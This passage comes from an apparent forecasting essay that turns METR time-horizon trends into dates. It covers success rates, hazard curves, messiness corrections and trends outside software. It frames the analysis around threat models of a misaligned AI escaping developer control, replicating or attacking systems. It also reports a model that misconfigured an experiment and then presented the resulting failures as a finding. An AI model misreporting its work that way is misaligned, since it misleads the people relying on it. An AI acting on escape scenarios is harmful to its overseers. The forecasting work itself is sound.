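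A failure that someone notices has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI outside its developer's control has to complete ten separate tasks, and any failure alerts people who shut it down. To have a 50% chance of completing all ten, it needs a 93% success rate on each. For a hundred tasks, it needs 99.3%. If people notice only one failure in five and the AI can retry after the others, the rate it needs on each of the ten tasks falls to 74%.

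AI research lies between these cases, because a company can discard failed work but has already used time and computing power on it. Most published requirements for automating AI research use a success rate of 80%. Some ordinary work requires a higher rate. METR notes that tasks where errors are costly and hard to check may need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

### The conversion formula

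Solving METR's logistic formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As before, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, now measured with natural logarithms. (The invented example near the start used base-2 logarithms, so its slope of 0.6 corresponds to 0.87 here.) At an 80% success rate, the fraction in the bracket is one quarter, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller *β*, which means a flatter curve, makes the gap larger.

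For Claude Opus 4.6, METR measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Their ratio is 10.3, so *β* is about 0.6. The 80% horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach the current 50% horizon, which takes about a year at 3.6 months per doubling.

### Constant and falling hazard

Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025, based on the constant risk of failure that Tadepalli later adopted. Statisticians call this risk, here counted per minute of human working time, the hazard. When it is constant, the chance of success decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula for the horizon needs no slope:

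$$t_p = h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Ord's explanation for the pattern was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, any of which can ruin the whole, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two formulas give:

| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Horizon with constant hazard | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
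| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | 12 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3.4 | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1.6 |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5.3 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 2.7 |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 11.1 | 10 minutes | 6.1 |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the date by six months with constant hazard and by twelve months on METR's curve. Requiring 99% delays it by 22 months with constant hazard and by 40 months on METR's curve.

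A constant hazard rate looked reasonable when Ord proposed it. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the ratio for the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 0.25, which was within the noise. But it already didn't fit human performance. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

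Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times that has one more parameter than Ord's model:

$$p = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale *λ* sets how long the agent typically lasts. If *κ* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *κ* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value.

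Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not rely on the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit somewhat better.

Compared with the constant hazard in Ord's first model, a falling hazard means that agents do worse on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones. Scenarios that require high reliability therefore arrive later, and scenarios that allow retries without penalty arrive sooner. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 10% chance of completing a 480-hour task, compared with a 40-hour task under constant hazard. The 480-hour figure is unreliable because it is far beyond the longest task in the set.

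Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. The two curves give almost the same horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%. But Ord reports that at 99% the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve implies, so reaching a given task length would take another 4.3 doublings, or 16 months.

### Why the curve cannot show what happens during a task

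A falling hazard does not establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks, some much harder than others.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for some agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If it had a 72% chance of getting through each further hour, it would succeed on only 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 25%, almost all of them easy ones. The hazard therefore appears to fall over time when the tasks are combined, even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

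Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve of success rate against task length is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Claude Opus 4.6 meets this condition, and more data of the same kind would not show which of the three is true.

Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Tasks of similar length therefore differ a great deal in whether a given agent can do them at all.

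Zhao estimated that the risk of failure rises during a task for nine of the ten strongest models on TH1.1. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the analysis supported that conclusion for none of the ten. The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested that assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The results show that making a task longer can make its early steps harder, though these are not agent tasks. METR's data cannot separate this effect from a risk of failure that rises as the agent works.

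*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found that the hazard rises during a task, with success collapsing in as few as 16 steps when the agent directed itself. Ord's retraction of constant hazard still holds for how success varies across tasks, but a forecaster should not assume that an AI halfway through a scenario task has passed the part where it is most likely to fail.

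### Several successes in a row

Some scenarios require an agent to succeed every time it repeats a task, such as moving to a new server whenever someone shuts down the old one. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao reports, calculated the task length at which four attempts at the same task have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average across the models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1.

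Requiring four successes in a row delays the date by only about 1.2 doublings, or four to five months. If each attempt faced the same constant hazard of failure, independently of the others, tasks would have to be a quarter as long, which is a delay of two doublings. The delay is smaller because an agent that succeeds once at a task will probably succeed at it again.

The same pattern appears on τ-bench, which tests agents on using tools and talking to simulated users. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on all eight of eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts were independent, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* also notes that a consistent agent and an erratic one can have the same 50% horizon.

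The smaller penalty applies only to repetitions of one task. If a scenario needs four different tasks of the same length, the agent may be unable to do one of them at all. To have even odds of completing all four, it needs a success rate of about 84% on tasks of that length, which takes more doublings to reach than 80% does.

### Whether the gap has been stable

If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, a forecaster who requires 80% success instead of 50% can add the same delay to every date. The two grew at nearly the same rate in METR's original data, where the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. The first figures METR published for later models suggest that the gap between the two horizons then widened. The figures for GPT-5 and o3 appear in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments.

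| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 | 3.4 |

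Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon every 5.4 months. If these rates continued, the delay from requiring 80% success rather than 50% would keep growing.

Much of the widening probably comes from how METR fits the curves. Until March 2026, a calculation error made every curve slightly too flat, which generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. In Zhao's separate fits, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.0 on TH1 and 5.7 on TH1.1, far below the 10.7 in the table.

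That does not explain Claude Opus 4.6, which still has a ratio of almost 10 in Zhao's fits. Its curve is flat partly because it occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these, so a few failures flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by pretending that the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the change only improved its results. The ratio fell to about four.

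METR also tried fitting one slope for all models. It tested each type of curve by hiding a group of related tasks and predicting the results, and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. A shared slope assumes that the ratio is the same for every model, so its better predictions suggest that most of the apparent differences in the ratio are noise.

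With a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. The gap is 2.4 doublings, a better central estimate than the 3.4 from that model's own curve. This gap also supports the earlier assumption, in the requirements for AI research, that today's agents have an 80% horizon of about a fifth of their 50% horizon.

At the central doubling time of four months, requiring an 80% success rate delays the work-month horizon from July 2027 to May 2028, and the work-year horizon from October 2028 to July 2029. If the gap is 3.4 doublings, the delayed dates become September 2028 and November 2029. All these dates are for tasks like METR's, and Naam reports much shorter 80% horizons for work inside AI companies.

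### A tenfold disagreement about 80%

A reanalysis by Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the 80% horizon about ten times lower. Its model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, so the 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is much shorter, because at high success rates hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it.

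Moss calculated an 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 21 minutes on an average task and less than one minute on a random one, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Assuming exponential growth, agents would reach an 80% horizon of one work-month in February 2029 on average tasks and in October 2030 on random ones. If growth speeds up, the gap between the two dates shrinks from 20 months to 11.

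A forecaster who knows only the length of a scenario task should use the figure for random tasks, since the task could be one of the hard ones. Moss at first thought that METR's horizons were for average tasks and therefore too optimistic. In the comments, Thomas Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every task at each length, hard and easy, so its result is closer to the figure for random tasks. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that METR's figure was equivalent to the one for random tasks.

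Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that also used random tasks. Barry's model gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates. Barry guessed that Moss had mistaken errors in the human times for differences in difficulty, because Moss's model treats estimated task lengths as if they were as accurate as measured ones.

Barry's explanation is plausible, given how rough the estimated lengths are. But neither statistical model is conclusive, and Moss thinks current 80% horizons depend heavily on the statistician's prior assumptions. For the newest AI model Kwa compared, Moss's estimate was about five minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. If Barry's were twice METR's, the two reanalyses would differ by four doublings, or more than a year at the recent rate.

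A reasonable range for the gap between 50% and 80% success is 1.6 to 3.4 doublings. The low end comes from Ord's constant hazard model and the high end from Claude Opus 4.6's curve. At 3.6 months per doubling, requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the date by six to twelve months. Moss's result lies outside this range, and accepting it would add about another year.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

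METR's 80% horizons are already partly extrapolated. The curve relating each agent's success rate to task length has only two parameters, so its upper and lower ends cannot move separately. METR notes that if an agent improves on tasks where it usually fails, the curve can flatten and the agent's 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

At 99%, the problem is much greater. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, more than the 228 in all of TH1.1. A less varied set might omit the kind of task that makes an agent fail in actual use. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them accurately.

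Faulty tasks would also matter more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Stricter rates would require an impractical number of tasks. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the competing curves apart at a failure rate of around 0.01%.

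Extrapolation is even less reliable because the success rate barely changes with task length between two and thirty minutes. METR's curve puts Claude Opus 4.6's 90% horizon at 18 minutes, within this range. A small change in ability could therefore move the horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, or the other way, though a smooth curve through the whole range hides this sensitivity.

If Ord's twentyfold difference applies to Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull curve puts the model's 99% horizon more than 15 doublings below its 50% horizon. That is a delay of 56 months, compared with 40 on METR's curve and 22 with constant hazard. The choice of curve can therefore move the date by almost three years, and the data do not support one curve over the others at that success rate. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, but a forecaster would still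 need to know how long those horizons are now.

People reach 99% reliability by checking their work, and an AI could do the same. The studies of human reliability that METR mentions suggest that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Suppose an AI succeeds 90% of the time, a check catches nine out of ten failures, and the AI can redo the work whenever the check finds a failure. If the new attempts are independent, the AI ends up with a correct result 98.9% of the time.

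When a scenario seems to need a 99% success rate, the forecaster is therefore better off asking which failures the AI could catch and repair before they did damage. If those repairs lower the required rate to 80%, the forecaster can use the delay of six to twelve months. If one uncaught failure would end the scenario and no check is possible, the forecaster can't get a usable date from the trend.

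## Correcting for tasks that are messier than the benchmark

The dates so far apply to tasks like METR's, which come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. A task in a catastrophe scenario may have neither. An AI hiding from its developer would have to work out for itself what the developer can see, and no test could confirm that it was still hidden. Agents do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, so the estimated date must be later.

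Kwa and colleagues measured part of the effect in 2025. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which describe ways that difficult real-world work differs from typical benchmark tasks. The factors include whether resources are limited, whether the task is novel and whether the environment changes while the agent works. They also noticed in records of failed attempts that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given.

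Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, and progress on the messier tasks showed no sign of levelling off. This suggests that messiness shortens agents' horizons by a fairly constant factor. However, the comparison covers a narrow range of messiness, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

Agents commonly fail by abandoning a task too early, and they probably do so more often outside benchmarks, because messy work has no failing test to show that they have not finished. OpenAI's o1 did this in 16 of its 32 failed attempts, compared with 8 of 31 for the older GPT-4, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

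METR gives another reason to expect benchmarks to overstate what agents can do in real work. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can score, and they train heavily on such tasks. To avoid the overstatement, a benchmark would need to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which METR considers hard to achieve.

### Work that people have to judge

METR's November 2026 update included several tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research, including designing AI evaluations. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. This may be the same test, based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, that METR (2026) used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

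The results for evaluation design are harder to interpret. None of the evaluations was useful, yet METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would find useful. Models have therefore improved at a task that can't be scored automatically, but these ratings don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

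METR (2026) saw similar weaknesses in June when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

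By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own staff work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

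The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for the tested models so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed this work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

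Epoch's scores may understate progress, because Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the October test once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A forecaster also cannot convert a score of 65% into a task horizon in hours without success rates on real tasks of known length.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published such data, and its September 2026 post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* describes the method. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a human would probably need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

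Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this does not mean that agents can complete such tasks alone.

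Naam bases his argument on the sequel from 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, and on Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He compares the 80% horizons inside the two companies with the horizons that benchmarks imply. To get a benchmark figure for models METR has not measured, he converts their ECI scores into METR horizons. The table gives Naam's results as multiples of each company's internal horizon:

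| 80% horizon compared with the internal one | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The bottom row uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

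The top row is the fairest measure of messiness because it compares the same model on two kinds of work. The bottom row also includes any lead the best models had over the ones each company was using. Its figure of 26.7 hours also looks too high, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of only about eight hours.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If Naam's 12 minutes comes from the same measure of success, a logistic curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours on METR's tasks.

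Results also vary a lot within AI research. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If both kinds of task were equally long, and success fell with task length as steeply as on METR's curve, that gap would correspond to a 17-fold difference in horizon. The coding tasks are probably longer, so the true difference is likely smaller, but a single correction for "AI research" would still be wrong for many AI research tasks.

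### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI is a poor basis for estimating horizons. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives this objection some support. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall but 164 on software engineering, so an estimate based on the overall score would overstate its software horizon.

An error of two points is far too small to explain the gap. If two points meant a 33-fold difference in horizon, the four points between GPT-5.6 Sol (162) and GPT-6 Astra would mean a more than thousandfold difference. The conversion also gives a plausible answer, since multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, close to the eight hours implied by METR's tests.

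Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Such a lead could not have caused the gaps in the top row of the table, because each gap compares a model with itself. It could still affect the arrival date if Anthropic's agents handle messy work much better. But Claude Fable 5.1 only tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's staff tasks, though Lee gives Fable a three-point lead in software engineering.

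Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but outsiders cannot check. Naam criticises the company for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. METR has seen internal data, but notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers may ask agents for things that nobody could do, because the necessary data are missing or the idea does not work. METR checks its tasks to remove such cases, but a company's records of everyday work will contain some. They lower the 80% horizon sharply, since agents have to do better on the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. Using a curve on which the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's tests, the effect is:

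| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the rest | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Correct |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 times too short |
| 15% | 94% | 5 times too short |
| 19% | 99% | 32 times too short |
| More than 20% | Over 100% | None exists |

Impossible tasks could therefore produce almost the whole 33-fold gap if they made up 19% of the data. But they shorten the 50% horizon much less, and the gap there is also large. The two OpenAI figures, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, fit a curve of the same steepness if about 13% of the tasks are impossible. On the possible tasks, the 50% horizon would then be about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, both roughly 12 times shorter than on METR's tasks.

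This calculation uses only two data points and an assumed slope, so the factor of 12 is rough. It also depends on whose hours the classifier estimates. METR counts the time of people new to a project, and an OpenAI researcher would need less. If newcomers would need 2.5 times as long as those researchers, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about fivefold. But researchers probably don't give agents tasks they consider hopeless for AI, so a company's work as a whole may be messier than the tasks in the data.

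### A constant factor or a slower trend

The simplest correction is to multiply the required horizon by a messiness factor *k*:

$$\text{months to arrival} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{k \times \text{required horizon}}{\text{current benchmark horizon}}\right)$$

If messiness shortens agents' horizons by a factor of *k*, the forecaster adds log<sub>2</sub> *k* doublings, whatever the length of the task. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a threefold reduction adds just under six months, a tenfold reduction adds 12 months (3.3 doublings), and a fortyfold reduction adds 19 months.

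If horizons also grow more slowly on messy work than on METR's tasks, the delay increases with the length of the required task. The forecaster then has to replace *D* with the doubling time for messy work, which nobody has measured reliably. The table compares an example value of seven months with the central estimate of four months for METR's tasks. All dates start from a 40-hour benchmark horizon in November 2026 and use a 50% success rate.

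| Correction | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| Tenfold factor | September 2028 | November 2029 |
| Seven-month doubling time | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Both | January 2030 | February 2032 |

The tenfold factor delays both tasks by 13 months. The slower trend alone delays the work-month by six months and the work-year by 17.

Naam's best evidence for a slower trend is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon between June and October 2026. But a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts only a 2.2-fold increase over those four months. Small changes in the data can hide an increase of that size, since METR almost doubled Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon just by changing the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes.

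The mix of tasks was changing too. OpenAI reports that between January and August its researchers began giving agents more high-level work. If tasks of a given length became messier, the internal horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents' ability did.

Horizons could also plausibly grow more slowly on messy work, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. If horizons double every four months on checkable work and every seven months on messy work, the gap doubles about every nine months. A tenfold gap would then have taken 31 months to open, starting in spring 2024, roughly when companies began training models for long agent tasks. The gap's present size is therefore compatible with a slower trend on messy work.

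However, the 2025 comparison found similar trends on messier and cleaner tasks, although it ended before most of the recent growth. METR's staff also saw clear improvement in evaluation design over the past year. The evidence weakly favours a constant factor, mainly because no one has followed messy work for long enough to measure a slower trend. If OpenAI publishes another year of data on a fixed mix of tasks, forecasters could use it to determine whether the factor is constant.

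For work like that inside AI companies, 10 is a reasonable choice for *k*, with a range from 3 to 40. *k* is much more certain to be well above 1 than to be close to 10. A forecaster should also calculate the date with a seven-month doubling time as a pessimistic case, especially if the task would take a person a year or more.

Some scenario tasks need a different factor. Speeding up a program is close to METR's tasks and may need almost no correction. Rogue replication would probably need a larger correction, because the agent would face opponents who change their methods, and some mistakes would be irreversible. Nobody has measured agents on work with all these features, so the forecaster has to guess how large the correction should be.

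In the invented testing project, planning and assembly would take a newcomer 120 hours, and no program could score the plan. Without a correction, agents reach a 120-hour horizon around the end of May 2027. A correction factor of 10 raises the required horizon to 1,200 hours and moves the date to July 2028. The range of factors from 3 to 40 gives dates from December 2027 to March 2029.

The forecaster must also avoid counting the same difficulty twice. Comparing OpenAI's 12-minute 80% horizon directly with METR's 40-hour 50% horizon gives a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings, but 2.3 of those come from the higher success rate. Anyone who has already added a delay for 80% success should exclude those 2.3 doublings. Lifland's requirement of ten work-years for automating AI research already includes an allowance for poor feedback, so multiplying it by 10 again would wrongly delay the date by about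 a year.

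## Carrying the trend over to work outside software

Even after correcting for messiness, the dates apply only to software work. A misaligned AI might also have to break into computer systems, persuade people, run an organisation or get laboratory work done. To estimate when agents could do such a task, a forecaster needs to know their current horizon in that field and how long it takes to double.

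METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows how far both can differ from the software figures. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 50 times shorter than for software, and Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months per doubling. The table applies these two extremes to the 40-hour software horizon of November 2026 and the central doubling time of four months:

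| Field | Current horizon | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 hours | 4 months | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| Shorter horizon | 48 minutes | 4 months | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| Slower growth | 40 hours | 20 months | April 2030 | April 2036 |
| Both | 48 minutes | 20 months | September 2039 | September 2045 |

As with messiness, a shorter horizon delays both tasks equally, here by 23 months, while slower growth delays the longer task more, by seven and a half years for the work-year compared with 33 months for the work-month. The doubling time is also harder to measure than the horizon, because it requires comparable results for several generations of models rather than one round of testing.

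### METR's comparison of fields

For the 2025 study, METR used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and at least a rough estimate of how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new experiments. Where it had results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it fitted the usual S-shaped curve to them.

Most benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which cannot determine both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of task length, and solved for the horizon *h* that would produce the observed score *s*:

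$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(0.6\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the human time for task *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of getting it right by guessing. On questions with four options, *c* is 0.25, so a score of 60% means the model can solve only about 47% of them without guessing. When METR tried the shortcut on its own tasks, the result was usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. The errors can be much larger when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

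Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every field where METR could calculate a horizon.

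METR concluded that agents that could replace people for only seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. Going from one minute to a work-week in five years takes 11.2 doublings, or one about every five months. At the self-driving rate, horizons would grow only eightfold in that time.

The study gives little guidance on which of these paths a new field will follow. Computer use was its only field with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such fields catch up or stagnate. Some gaps may close suddenly. The researchers who built OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow problem that better tools might fix.

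METR also notes that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make the typical doubling time look too short. None of the benchmarks tests persuasion, and METR says they mostly leave out the main skills of management. Four-month doubling times in several other fields are not enough reason to assume the same for persuasion or management.

### Offensive cybersecurity

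Two groups have now measured a separate trend for cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons on a set of self-contained tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period.

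Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. Reaching a work-week from there takes 7.2 doublings. The horizon would get there in July 2028 if it doubles every 4.7 months and in July 2030 if it doubles every eight months, a two-year difference that comes from three months of new data.

The actual date may be sooner than even the earlier estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI could not say whether this was the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tasks are now too short to show where these models begin to fail.

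The token limit also lowers the measured horizons. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In AISI's larger simulated attacks, recent models gained more than older ones from a bigger token budget, so the limit may make horizon growth look slower than it is.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten security professionals. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

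Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, so its horizon on offensive security tasks was two doublings behind, or 11 months at Lyptus's recent rate. Part of that gap may come from Lyptus's limit of two million tokens. The software trend, delayed by up to a year, is therefore a fair approximation for intrusion tasks. Estimates for attacks on defended systems also need the correction for messiness, because neither trend measures how agents perform against people trying to stop them.

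### Operating a computer like an office worker

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) provides a check on METR's trend for computer use. It contains 108 workflows, such as claiming travel expenses with receipts scattered across email, a bank account and an old report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although leading models of that generation score about 80% on the original.

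In March 2025, the computer-use horizon was about two minutes, a fiftieth of the 100-minute horizon for software. If it doubled every four months, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026. The results are consistent with this. Agents could do most two-minute tasks, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. This is a rough check, because the new tasks are also messier. Messages arrive midway and change what the agent has to do.

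Horizons are also less useful in this field because human time predicted how many steps agents took better than it predicted how well they did. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning that five models averaged more than 70% of the available points. Another 44% were hard, with an average below 30%. In one booking task, a pop-up window moves across the screen. A person can easily close it, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

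Task length still mattered. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, and no model in the comparison fully completed any task longer than 163 minutes. A long enough horizon therefore seems necessary for computer work but not sufficient. Forecasters should treat the date from the trend as the earliest plausible one, unless they have checked that the task contains nothing like the moving window.

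### When success hardly depends on length

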